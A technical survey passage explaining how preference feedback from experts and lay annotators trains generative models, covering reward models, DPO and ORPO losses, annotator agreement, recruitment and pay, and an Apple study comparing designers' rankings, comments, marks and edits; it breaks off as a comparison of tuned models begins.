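# Collecting expert preference feedback to train generative models in specialised fields

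## How preference feedback trains a generative model

Generative models produce text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Developers first train them on very large collections of existing material. This lets the models produce a wide range of outputs, but it does not make the ones people want more likely than others. Developers usually address this with preference feedback. People compare outputs, and further training makes outputs like the preferred ones more likely.

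Most of the large public collections of such comparisons come from ordinary users or hired annotators. They can judge everyday pictures well enough, but they are less suited to judging a tissue slide, a radiology report or the layout of a banking app, which can look right to nearly everyone and still contain a mistake that a pathologist, a radiologist or a designer would catch at once. Here, an expert is a person with professional training or practice in the field of the output, so a careful annotator with a week's briefing does not count. The generator is the model whose outputs people judge.

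Some generative models, notably language models, build an output piece by piece and assign a probability to each possible next piece. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen pieces gives the probability of the whole output, which several training methods require.

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. To train one, a developer adds a known amount of random noise to a real image and adjusts the network until it predicts that noise well from the noisy image and its caption. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) generated images in 40 steps and scored the network's guess at the final picture along the way. Every candidate scored low up to step 15, and the scores could separate good pictures from bad ones only from about step 30. The researchers also note that diffusion gives no probability for the finished image, so methods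 built for text cannot be applied directly.

### From a verdict to a score

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard loop that developers had been using on language models. The generator produces two outputs for the same request, and a person marks one as better. The marked outputs form a preference pair. The developer then trains a reward model, a second network that takes a request and an output and returns a single number, to score preferred outputs above rejected ones. Next, the developer fine-tunes the generator towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The developer can then repeat the process with new outputs from the fine-tuned generator.

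Asking judges to compare outputs, rather than mark each out of ten, avoids relying on an absolute scale. People calibrate such a scale differently, so one judge's seven is another's five. *VA-Judger* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which collected judgements on generated video with sound, gives this usual reason for choosing comparisons.

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the scores to the verdicts. If outputs A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is

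P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for one pair, which training tries to make small, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the verdict the judge actually returned.

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The gap of 0.8 gives a predicted probability of 0.69 that a judge prefers A. If the judge did prefer A, the loss is 0.37. If the judge preferred B, to which the model gave a probability of only 0.31, the loss is 1.17.

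Training adjusts the gap between the two scores in proportion to the probability the model had assigned to the verdict opposite the label. That probability is 0.31 when the label agrees with the scores and 0.69 when it does not, so a reversed label moves this pair's scores more than twice as far as a correct one. Occasional labelling errors mostly average out in a set of half a million pairs, but they may not in a set of five hundred.

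The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding five to both does not change the result. Comparing answers to the same request therefore cannot show whether a good answer to one request is better than a good answer to another. The formula also assumes that everyone's choices reflect the same underlying scores, which is false when two experts have opposite standards.

### From a score to a changed generator

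For language models, the older method is reinforcement learning. The generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training raises the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the generator's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of outputs it was fitted on, and because the generator may otherwise produce only a few high-scoring answers.

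Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. The derivation starts from that same penalised objective, whose best solution has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each output, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and rescale so that everything sums to one. Turned round, this expresses the reward through the ratio between the new probability and the old one, plus a rescaling term that depends only on the request. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula makes the awkward rescaling term cancel, because both outputs answer the same request. What remains is a loss on the generator itself. With W for the preferred output, L for the rejected one, p for the generator in training and q for a frozen copy of the starting model, it is

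loss = −log σ( β log(p(W)/q(W)) − β log(p(L)/q(L)) ), averaged over all preference pairs.

The first ratio measures how much more probable the preferred output has become since training began, and the second measures the same change for the rejected output. The loss falls as the first ratio rises relative to the second. Both ratios compare the model being trained with the frozen copy, and β sets how much a given departure from that copy affects the loss.

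At the start p equals q, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of W and halves that of L, the loss drops to 0.22 with β at 1, but only to 0.63 with β at 0.1. With the smaller β, the generator has to move much further from its starting point to reach the same loss. The loss can fall even if W becomes less probable, as long as the probability of L falls by a larger factor.

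Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as the reinforcement learning they compared it with in tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes both methods as independent of the type of output. This is true of the algebra, but the paper's image experiments used a generator that produces pictures as a sequence of discrete pieces and therefore has the probabilities DPO needs. For diffusion models, which lack these probabilities, *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists Diffusion-DPO among the methods for training directly on preferences. Diffusion-DPO replaces each probability with a substitute based on how accurately the network removes noise from that image.

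Reward-weighted fine-tuning is simpler. The generator makes a batch of samples, the reward model scores each one, and the developer continues ordinary training on those samples, weighting each by its reward. A sample with a reward of 0.9 has nine times the influence of one with 0.1. Low-reward samples have little influence, but the method doesn't push the generator away from them, whereas the second ratio in DPO does. Xu and colleagues consider this kind of method indirect and expect only mild gains from it. Their alternative stops the denoising at a random late step, scores the predicted picture, and passes the reward model's gradient straight back into the generator.

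### Measuring whether judges agree

All of these methods use the verdicts as they are, so it matters whether a second judge would have given the same ones. Raw agreement, the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict, overstates their consistency because two people tossing coins would agree half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It subtracts chance agreement from the raw agreement, then divides the result by the maximum possible agreement above chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two judges agree on 70% of pairs in a balanced two-way choice, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. The same raw agreement gives a much lower kappa when both judges favour one answer. If they were judging whether an image is acceptable, and each said yes 80% of the time, chance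 agreement would be 68% and kappa would be about 0.06.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges and with missing labels, and it can count small differences on a rating scale as less serious than large ones. These features suit expert panels, where few members have time to label everything.

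Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, two rankings that agree on 70% of pairs have a tau of 0.4.

Most published figures for agreement between annotators of generated media are not corrected for chance, and they are not high. Xu and colleagues report 65.3% agreement, or a kappa of about 0.31 if each comparison is an even two-way choice. Ji and colleagues had ten annotators compare 100 pairs for each type of task and found 73.2% agreement for text but 58.7% for sound generated from text, or kappas of roughly 0.46 and 0.17 on the same assumption. When written critiques accompanied the comparisons, agreement on sound rose to 64.3%.

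Agreement rates also depend on which pairs are judged. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports agreement separately for each pair of models that made the images. It ranged from 61.6% to 93.1%, and was low where the two models were of similar quality. A study that pairs strong outputs with weak ones will therefore report high agreement whoever the judges are.

### From public image sets to scarce expert labels

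Researchers first used human comparisons to train game-playing programs and simulated robots, then language models that summarise, write stories and follow instructions. In 2023, three public datasets extended the method to images: ImageReward, the Human Preference Dataset v2 (Wu and colleagues) and *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues). *Pick-a-Pic* gathered its comparisons through a web application, where users typed a request, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the one they rejected.

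These sets are old by the field's standards, and the image models used to make them are long out of date, but researchers still use them. *FestDPO* (2026), for example, uses the second version of Pick-a-Pic, which has 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts.

All three 2023 papers use the word "expert", but none uses it to mean a professional in visual art. Xu and colleagues recruited their "experts" through a data annotation company. Wu and colleagues print "Expert" in a comparison table but explain in the text that their annotators had no special training in art appreciation. Kirstain and colleagues used their own friends and colleagues as "human experts".

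Those friends and colleagues predicted users' choices with 68.0% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for random guessing under a scoring rule that gives half marks for ties. A reward model trained on the dataset reached 70.5%. Kirstain et al. conclude that real users provide better ground truth than expert annotators. This seems right for pictures that people request for their own pleasure, but it does not apply to synthetic tissue slides, where the requester's taste is irrelevant.

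*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses professional judgement, but only to screen annotators. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs, and prospective annotators had to match their verdicts on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. The artists agreed with one another only 80% of the time. Apart from choices logged by users of the image service Midjourney, the labels came from 9 to 19 annotators per pair, and the reward model trained only on pairs where confidence in the verdict exceeded 95%. This filter keeps the data clean but removes the contested cases. The model also returns a spread around each score, where older models returned a single figure, which lets it treat doubtful comparisons as uncertain.

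| Dataset | Who judged | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward, Xu and colleagues | Annotators hired through a data company | 136,892 |
| Pick-a-Pic, first version, Kirstain and colleagues | Users of a web application | 583,747 for training |
| Human Preference Dataset v2, Wu and colleagues | 57 contractors, including 7 quality checkers | 798,090 |
| Human Preference Dataset v3, Ma and colleagues | Screened annotators and Midjourney users | 1.17 million |
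| VAPref-10K, Huang and colleagues | Annotators comparing video with sound | about 10,300 |

Recent reward models cover many more kinds of output. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) assembled 248,000 general preference pairs and another 69,000 that each include a written criterion, and tested reward models on nine tasks across text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. A language model wrote the criteria for those 69,000 pairs, and other models checked them. Jin and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry loss to train one reward model that returns only a score, and trained another that writes a critique first.

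Huang and colleagues also train a reward model that explains its judgements. Their pilot studies tested how far an AI judge, a general model prompted to compare outputs in place of a person, could replace their annotators. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human verdict on 80% of 200 pairs with an obvious quality gap, but on only 60% of 200 pairs of similar quality, which are common in specialised work. They paid people to label all 9,146 pairs of similar quality.

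Public preference datasets contain hundreds of thousands of comparisons, whereas those from designers or pathologists often contain hundreds or a few thousand judgements. *HarmoniDPO* (2026) describes large-scale human labelling as prohibitively expensive for sound that must match a video, because expert annotators have to assess subtle synchronisation. It uses automatic scores instead.

It is unclear how much the shortage of expert comparisons reduces accuracy. When Xu and colleagues cut their training data from about 8,000 prompts to 1,000, accuracy fell only from 65.1% to 63.1%. But each prompt had about 15 pairs on average, so the smaller set still contained around 15,000 comparisons, more than most expert datasets do.

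### When the score rises and the quality does not

A reward model only estimates quality, and fine-tuning pushes the generator towards whatever raises that estimate, including outputs that the model mistakenly scores too highly. Reward over-optimisation occurs when the reward score rises while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter definition that requires the true reward to fall.

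The experiment behind most discussion of the subject is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model played the part of the human judges and labelled the comparisons. The researchers fitted a second, proxy reward model to those labels, optimised a language model against the proxy, and watched the gold score. It climbed at first and then declined. For reinforcement learning the curve has the form

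R(d) = d (a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and of its training set. The peak lies at d = exp(a/b − 1), and at about 2.7 times that distance the whole gain has gone. A KL penalty did not help in the way one might hope: it let the proxy score climb higher for a given distance, with no measurable improvement in the gold score.

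DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to DPO-type methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

Huang and colleagues offer a possible example from practice. They compared two versions of one video generator, one trained on several automatic metrics and the other on their own reward model. The metric-trained version had the best score on DeSync, a measure of mismatch between sound and picture that was part of its reward, but 20 viewers chose its clips 27.6% of the time, against 62.3% for the other version. Huang and colleagues interpret the DeSync result as a sign of training to the metric. They may be right, but the version trained on their reward model scored worse on DeSync than the untrained generator did (0.59 against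 0.43, lower being better), so it may have lost some synchronisation while improving in other ways.

Benchmark accuracy does not reliably reveal a reward model's weaknesses. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports two reward models that score the same on a standard benchmark but differ by 6.4 points at detecting hallucinations (statements the image does not support). Training the reward model further on the generator's own outputs, labelled by an automatic checker, reduced hallucinations in the generator's captions but lowered the reward model's score on every benchmark.

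Outside a synthetic set-up, developers have no gold score to track. To find out whether quality has started to fall, they have to show new outputs to people who can judge them. In a specialised field, this uses more of the expert time that the reward model was meant to save.

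## Finding experts and paying for their judgement

A team that wants expert feedback first has to decide who counts as an expert. In published datasets, "expert" can mean a licensed specialist, a working professional in a field that doesn't require a licence, or a general annotator with some training for one task.

### Who counts as an expert

Medicine has the clearest standard for choosing experts, since a professional body has already examined them. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (2026), four board-certified radiologists with 4 to 20 years of experience judged whether chest X-rays were real or generated. Designers, film editors and musicians usually have no comparable licence, so researchers look for paid experience instead. *VideoA11y* (2025), a study of AI-written video descriptions for people who cannot see the screen, used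 seven professional audio describers as judges, each with more than three years of paid experience.

Some video benchmarks use the word "expert" more loosely. Six "domain experts" helped build the test in *MSAVBench* (2026), which compares models that generate video with sound. All are full-time researchers in AI generation, with graduate degrees in computer vision, multimedia or audio signal processing. They understand how the models work but may not have experience as directors or sound editors. *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (2026) describes 60 "experts" who received task-specific training and then judged, among other things, the "directorial creation" in generated videos.

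For *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 120,000 preference pairs for models that answer questions about images and video. They argue for human labels partly because GPT-4o did much worse than "human experts" at comparing answers. More than 50 annotators labelled the data over two months, following detailed written standards. The paper gives no field qualifications for them, so they are best described as trained generalists. Eight researchers in multimodal AI checked the work periodically, and annotators redid the poor samples.

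This is probably enough for most of the questions. Models trained on the labels gained 11% on average in conversational ability, and their unsafe behaviour fell by 57%. But the questions also cover medicine and mathematics. When every answer to a question was poor, the annotators had to write a correct one themselves, which could require medical training if the question was about a medical image.

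### Where expert and lay verdicts part

The most informative comparison comes from *Sci-VBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,500 science videos that ten generators had made from 150 requests. An expert from the relevant discipline scored each video from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Two separate groups of non-experts then scored the same videos. One group saw only the request and the video. The other also had a guide that an expert had written for that request, describing what should happen in the video and what would earn each score.

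The table gives the correlation between each group's scores and the experts'. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means no linear relation. The last column is for Qwen3.5-397B, an open model used as an AI judge.

| Criterion | Non-experts without the guide | Non-experts with the guide | AI judge with the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture quality | 0.832 | 0.847 | 0.535 |
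| Match to the request | 0.741 | 0.833 | 0.739 |
| Scientific and causal correctness | 0.682 | 0.825 | 0.717 |
| Consistency over time and space | 0.703 | 0.796 | 0.545 |

Non-experts judged picture quality almost as well without the guide as with it. Their unguided scores were furthest from the experts' on scientific correctness, where a convincing video can still reverse cause and effect or break a conservation law. The guide closed much of that gap. The experts' scores look fairly stable, with a kappa of 0.84 when a second expert rescored 300 of the videos.

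These results call for caution, partly because the experts also had the guide and no group of experts worked without it. We therefore can't tell how much of the low figure of 0.682 comes from a lack of knowledge and how much from a lack of instructions. Zhang, Song and colleagues also left out any concept that a viewer could not check from the video alone, which favours judgements that an expert can write down. The experts were 11 undergraduates, 45 graduate students and five of the paper's authors, each matched to a subject. Practising engineers or doctors might disagree with lay people more than this group did.

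The guides don't remove the need for experts either. Someone who knows the field had to write one for every request, with about 160 words of text plus a separate scoring scale for each criterion. The saving comes later, because each guide can be reused for any number of videos made from the same request.

*Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (2024) also found that training narrowed a gap between two groups of annotators, although neither group consisted of experts in the sense used here. The "professional" annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and the others were volunteers the laboratory had recruited. Both groups picked the better video from each pair. Before training, the two groups ranked the generators differently. After training with instructions and examples, the volunteers agreed with the Mechanical Turk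 workers nearly as well as those workers agreed with one another.

More experienced readers do not always make better judgements. In *Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis* (2021), ten readers in three groups with different levels of experience each looked at 300 CT images, half of them synthetic. The groups identified 58.0%, 60.5% and 59.8% correctly, where guessing would have given 50%, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But telling a synthetic scan from a real one is a different task from finding a medical error in it, and a reader could be good at only one of them.

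Artists and lay people may not choose very differently among images they have generated themselves. In *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), both groups generated images and picked one of four variants each time. Over 758 trials, the researchers found no difference between the groups in how well the chosen variant suited the task (p = 0.71). But they measured this with an automatic similarity score, and each person saw different images, so the study could easily have missed a difference in taste.

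### Recruiting, briefing and blinding professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually demanding selection of experts. In this OpenAI benchmark, professionals from 44 occupations compare pieces of work such as slide decks, spreadsheets, audio and video. The benchmark is used to evaluate models, not to train them, and the only model produced from the professionals' verdicts was an experimental automatic grader.

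OpenAI recruited experts to write tasks, requiring at least four years in their occupation and a record of recognition, promotion and management. Applicants also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks to the full set, and the experts had an average of 14 years of experience. OpenAI brought in additional professionals to grade the results, so the 14-year average may not apply to the graders.

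A grader read a request with its reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and explained the ranking. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The main results use nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, so grading one model took roughly 2,000 hours, about a working year for one person.

Even with this much care, the graders often disagreed. A verdict counted as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement was one minus the difference between two verdicts. It averaged 71% between professionals and 66% between professionals and the automatic grader. When other professionals reviewed GPT-5 work that had lost to the human version, they favoured the GPT-5 version in 23% of their ratings.

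The 71% agreement is not corrected for chance. Krippendorff's alpha can make that correction for ordered scales, although Patwardhan and colleagues consider the usual corrected measures less suitable because the verdicts are ordered. If there were no ties and neither side had an advantage, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa about 0.42. Ties and one-sided contests both raise chance agreement, so the actual kappa is probably lower.

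A briefing can be instructions, a practice round or a worked example. Zhang, Song and colleagues gave their experts a short calibration set before scoring began. For *VGA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of generated video, film and video professionals first labelled a sample of clips to serve as examples, and crowd workers helped label the rest.

Judges should also not know where an output came from, because they may have opinions about a particular company or about AI in general. *TASTE* (2026), a set of designers' comparisons of generated graphic designs, used code-names for the image generators. In the chest X-ray study, the radiologists did not know how many images were synthetic, so they couldn't adjust their answers to match an expected share.

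Removing names does not always hide the source. GDPval scrubbed the file names but left the style and content alone, and acknowledges that graders may have recognised some models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Judges can also guess the source wrongly. In VideoA11y, professionals preferred the AI-written description for 33 of 47 videos, but they thought the more literal descriptions, which people had written, came from the AI. A judge prejudiced against AI could have marked down the human work.

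### From musicians' ratings to a song generator

*SongEval* (Yao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) contains ratings of 2,399 full-length songs, nearly all of them generated. Four annotators from a group of 16 rated each song from 1 to 5 on coherence, memorability, vocal phrasing, structure and overall musicality. According to the main text, the annotators had formal musical education, but the requirement in the appendix is "musical background or relevant auditory experience", which could admit a sound technician who has never studied music.

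Yao and colleagues presented the SongEval dataset as a way to evaluate songs and trained a network on it to predict the ratings. The network's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the annotators' scores on songs held back from training. Within months, other developers were using SongEval's automatic scores to train generators.

In *JAM*, Liu, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained a song generator with three rounds of DPO. In each round, the generator made five songs for each of 13,000 to 20,000 combinations of lyrics and style. The SongEval scorer rated all five, and the best and worst became a preference pair if their average scores differed by at least 0.15. Nobody labelled any new songs. *DiffRhythm+* (2025) describes much the same method for another song generator, with a different scorer for instrumental music, which SongEval cannot rate.

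The finished JAM scored between 4.2 and 4.4 on the five SongEval criteria, while four other generators scored 3.6 at most. This is weak evidence by itself, because JAM had trained on those scores. A separate automatic measure of production quality also rose during the three rounds, from 7.59 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and JAM made fewer errors in the sung words.

Fréchet Audio Distance, which measures how far a set of generated songs lies from professional recordings, worsened from 0.148 to 0.204. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training may have introduced artefacts or pulled the songs away from natural audio. When they added some training on real songs, the distance rose only to 0.179. They consider extensive listening tests on full songs prohibitively expensive and base these comparisons on automatic measures. It is therefore unclear whether the musicians who rated the original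 songs would prefer JAM before the first round or after the third.

### What the work pays

SongEval is one of the few papers to publish a pay rate for annotators, who earned $5 for each song they rated. With four ratings for each of 2,399 songs, their pay comes to $47,980. Yao and colleagues attribute a total of about $48,000 to song generation and access rights, but it looks much more like the annotators' pay, since subscriptions averaged only $30 per system.

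If the 16 annotators shared the work equally, each rated about 600 songs, listened for 35 hours and earned $3,000. They made about $85 an hour if they finished rating each song as it ended, or $43 if each song took twice its length to rate. Paying per song rewards rushing, which makes the instruction to hear every song to the end both important and hard to enforce. Paying by the hour removes that incentive, but the developer then pays for slow work.

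Other accounts are vaguer about pay. The designers in *TASTE* received "hourly market rates", and GDPval's professionals were "well compensated". Patwardhan and colleagues value each GDPval task using the median US wage for the occupation, which works out at about $42 an hour. At that rate, the 2,000 hours of grading for one model would cost more than $80,000, and people with long experience presumably charge more. None of this establishes a going rate for expert annotation in 2025 or 2026.

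Annotation time is better documented than pay. In MM-RLHF, the 9,575 image questions that called for long answers took annotators more than eight minutes each on average. That is nearly 1,300 hours for about a third of the dataset's questions, even if only one person handled each.

### When the seller of labels also supplies the evidence

Research teams often pay an outside company to manage annotators. Yao and colleagues hired a specialist audio annotation team, which ran the work, verified the annotators' qualifications and monitored their consistency. They describe this team as independent, and it may well have been independent of them, but it was also checking work it was responsible for. Patwardhan and colleagues thank unnamed "vendor partners" for their support.

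The conflict of interest is more serious when a company that sells expert labels also publishes the research showing that they are worth buying. Such a company could mislead buyers by leaving out results, without falsifying any. With the Sci-VBench data, for instance, it could report only that non-experts without a guide reached a correlation of 0.68 on scientific correctness, which would seem a good reason to hire experts for every video. But non-experts with the guide reached 0.83, which suggests hiring a few experts to write guides instead.

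A seller can also advertise a high agreement figure by pairing good outputs with bad ones, discarding contested items, or dropping annotators who often disagree with the rest. The seller usually decides who qualifies as an expert, too.

A developer that publishes evaluations of its own products has a related conflict of interest. OpenAI makes several of the models in GDPval, but a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, came first overall, which counts against simple favouritism. The automatic grader is more of a concern because it is based on OpenAI's GPT-5 and matched the professionals less well when it assessed capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers.

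Buyers can partly protect themselves by asking for every individual verdict, including the discarded ones, and by having someone other than the seller check the annotators' qualifications. They can also pay for a small comparison in which lay people get the same instructions as the experts. If the two groups agree, the buyer may need experts only to write the instructions.

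## Recording feedback as rankings, comments, marks or edits

*Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2026), an Apple study that first appeared in September 2025, compares rankings, written comments, comments attached to marked regions, and direct edits. The researchers gave designers equal time with each method, then trained a generator on each set of results. A designer could rank nearly 290 pairs of screens in an hour, or repair about 17 screens. The researchers did not test yes-or-no verdicts or checklists.

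### Four kinds of feedback on the same screens

Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open model for writing code, write 32 web pages for each of about 200 short descriptions of app screens. UIClip, an older network that scores screenshots of interfaces, then picked the best eight for each description. This spared the designers many pages with obvious faults, but it also made ranking harder because both screens in a pair had already passed the same filter.

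The 21 designers worked at Apple and had between 2 and more than 30 years of professional experience. Each joined a video call of about an hour and used the four methods in random order for 10.5 minutes each, giving a total of 3.7 hours of design time per method across all the designers. They received a meal voucher.

To rank, a designer looked at two screens made from the same description and chose the better design, or the better starting point if both were poor. To comment, the designer typed a list of criticisms of one screen. To mark, the designer drew boxes or points on the screen and wrote a remark for each. To edit, the designer opened the screen in Sketch, a drawing program that interface designers use at work, and changed it.

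The designers produced 1,063 rankings, 152 screens with comments, 181 screens with marks and 64 edited designs. Marking a screen took less time than commenting on one, even though designers made more remarks per screen when marking (2.7 against 1.9). A box already shows where the problem is, so the remark can be short. Remarks on marked screens averaged 42 characters, compared with 87 for free comments. Remarks attached to a region tended to be specific, such as a request for larger text, while free comments were more often about the screen as a whole.

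Ranking was also the least familiar task. The designers estimated that they spend 33% of their working time on work similar to editing, 26% each on work similar to commenting and marking, and 9% on work similar to ranking.

### How each kind becomes a preference pair

Only the rankings were preference pairs from the start. Edits needed little conversion, since the edited design could serve as the preferred output and the original as the rejected one. Wu and colleagues took the images of both designs from Sketch, because if they had compared an edited Sketch file with a browser screenshot, the reward model might have learned to recognise the drawing program.

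Designers who left comments or marks didn't produce an improved screen, so a language model made one. It received the page's code and the designer's comments, with an instruction to incorporate the feedback and return the complete page. For marks, each comment came with the code for the marked region. The researchers found that code by choosing the page element that overlapped most with the designer's box, relative to the combined area of the two. The rewritten page became the preferred output and the original became the rejected one.

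Qwen2.5-Coder 32B wrote the original pages and also rewrote them. It can probably follow a request to enlarge a heading, but a request to improve the information hierarchy is much less specific, and the model may well return a page that is different but no better. Wu and colleagues labelled the rewritten page as preferred without asking the designer to check it, so a sound comment could produce a wrong label.

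### How often other judges agreed

Six members of the research team, all specialists in human-computer interaction, chose the better screen in a sample of the pairs. They did not know which screen the designer had preferred or which method had produced the pair. Their 695 choices matched the designer's preference 61.7% of the time overall, but agreement differed greatly between methods.

| Feedback | Pairs | Seconds of design time per pair | Agreement with the judges | Estimated surplus of agreeing pairs |
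|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 1,063 | 12 | 49.2% | −17 |
| Comments | 152 | 87 | 57.3% | 22 |
| Marks | 181 | 73 | 63.6% | 49 |
| Edits | 64 | 207 | 76.1% | 33 |

If chance agreement is 50%, kappa is about −0.02 for rankings, 0.15 for comments, 0.27 for marks and 0.52 for edits. The last column multiplies kappa by the number of pairs to estimate how many more pairs would match the judges' choice than contradict it if the judges had looked at every pair. On this rough measure, 3.7 hours of marking produced more usable information than the same time spent editing, and the 1,063 rankings produced none.

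The overall percentage is close to the unweighted average of the four methods' percentages, so each method probably received about 170 ratings, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. Comments may therefore have done no better than chance. The margin for edits is wider because their ratings had to come from only 64 pairs.

Agreement also measures slightly different things for each method. For a ranking, it measures whether a designer and a researcher share a preference between two finished screens. For an edit, it measures whether the researcher sees the designer's change as an improvement, which is often easier to judge. With comments and marks, a disagreement could come from the designer's criticism or from the rewriting. The figures are a fair guide to which pairs have reliable labels, but they do not show that designers are more consistent when they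 use a drawing program.

### The reward model

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback, starting each time from a version of UIClip that had not been trained on human preferences. UIClip converts a screenshot and a text into lists of numbers and measures how well they match. Up to a scaling factor, a screen's score is its match with the description labelled "well-designed", minus 0.45 times its match with the same description labelled "poor design", minus 0.05 times its match with a text about a poorly designed empty screen.

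Training used a margin loss in place of the Bradley-Terry loss. With s₊ for the score of the preferred screen, s₋ for the score of the rejected one and m for the margin, it is

loss = max(0, s₋ − s₊ + m).

The margin was 0.01, so once the preferred screen scores at least 0.01 higher than the rejected one, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect on training. If the preferred screen scores 0.300 and the rejected one 0.296, the loss is 0.006. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is 0.014. With a Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, training keeps pushing the two scores apart, although ever more weakly.

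The designers had seen only the best eight pages out of each 32, so their feedback included few really bad screens. A reward model trained on it alone might have misjudged such screens. Wu and colleagues therefore drew additional pairs from all 32 pages and used UIClip's scores to pick the better page in each. Each draw had a one-half chance of using one of these machine-labelled pairs.

Training ran for 100 steps of 32 pairs each, so about 1,600 of the 3,200 pairs drawn would have come from designers. At that rate, the model trained on each edit about 25 times, each marked screen about 9 times and each ranking once or twice. To limit overfitting, the researchers trained only the last layer of the network. More passes over the rankings would probably not have helped, because their labels agree with other judges only half the time.

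### Training the generator with ORPO

Wu and colleagues then used the reward model to update the generator through ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) introduced in *ORPO*. ORPO trains on preference pairs, as DPO does, but it needs no separate round of ordinary fine-tuning beforehand and no frozen copy of the starting model, which saves memory.

When Hong and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train a small language model on only the preferred answers in a set of conversations, its probabilities for the rejected answers rose along with those for the preferred ones. The model was learning the general style of the conversations, which good and bad answers share, and the loss did not penalise the bad ones.

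ORPO adds a second term to discourage them. With W for the preferred output and L for the rejected one, the loss is

loss = −log p(W) − λ log σ( log( odds(W) / odds(L) ) ), where odds(Y) = p(Y) / (1 − p(Y)).

Here p is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the output's pieces, so that long outputs are not at a disadvantage. λ is the weight of the second term.

Suppose p(W) is 0.5 and p(L) is 0.4. The odds are 1 and 0.67, a ratio of 1.5. The first term is 0.69 and the second, with λ at 1, is 0.51. If training raises both probabilities by 0.1, the first term falls to 0.51, but the ratio is still 1.5, so the second term stays at 0.51. If training raises p(W) to 0.6 and lowers p(L) to 0.3, the ratio rises to 3.5 and the second term falls to 0.25. The first term also penalises a fall in p(W), which DPO's loss permits.

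In Hong and colleagues' tests, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained with ORPO won 71.8% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, with GPT-4 as the judge. The version trained with DPO won 50.6%. This DPO baseline may have been weak, because when they trained a larger model with DPO, its outputs were impossible to evaluate. Hong and colleagues set λ, the weight on the contrast, between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, while Wu and colleagues set it to 1.

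ORPO needs both the preferred and the rejected output in the form that the generator produces, which here is code. The designers' edits existed only as Sketch files, so Wu and colleagues could not use them at this stage. Instead, the generator wrote 32 pages for each of about 11,600 new descriptions, close to 400,000 pages in all, and the reward model scored a screenshot of every page. For each description, the page with the top score became the preferred output and a random page became the rejected one. Wu and colleagues then trained the generator on these pairs for one pass.

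As a result, 181 marked screens could influence a training set about sixty times larger, but no designer looked at any of the pairs used to train the generator.

### What the designers' feedback changed

The first comparison tested six versions of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B: the untuned model, one tuned with UIClip alone as the reward model, and one tuned with each kind of designer feedback. Judges saw a description and two screenshots, without model names, and picked the better design. Wu and colleagues turned the 405 choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players from their wins and losses.

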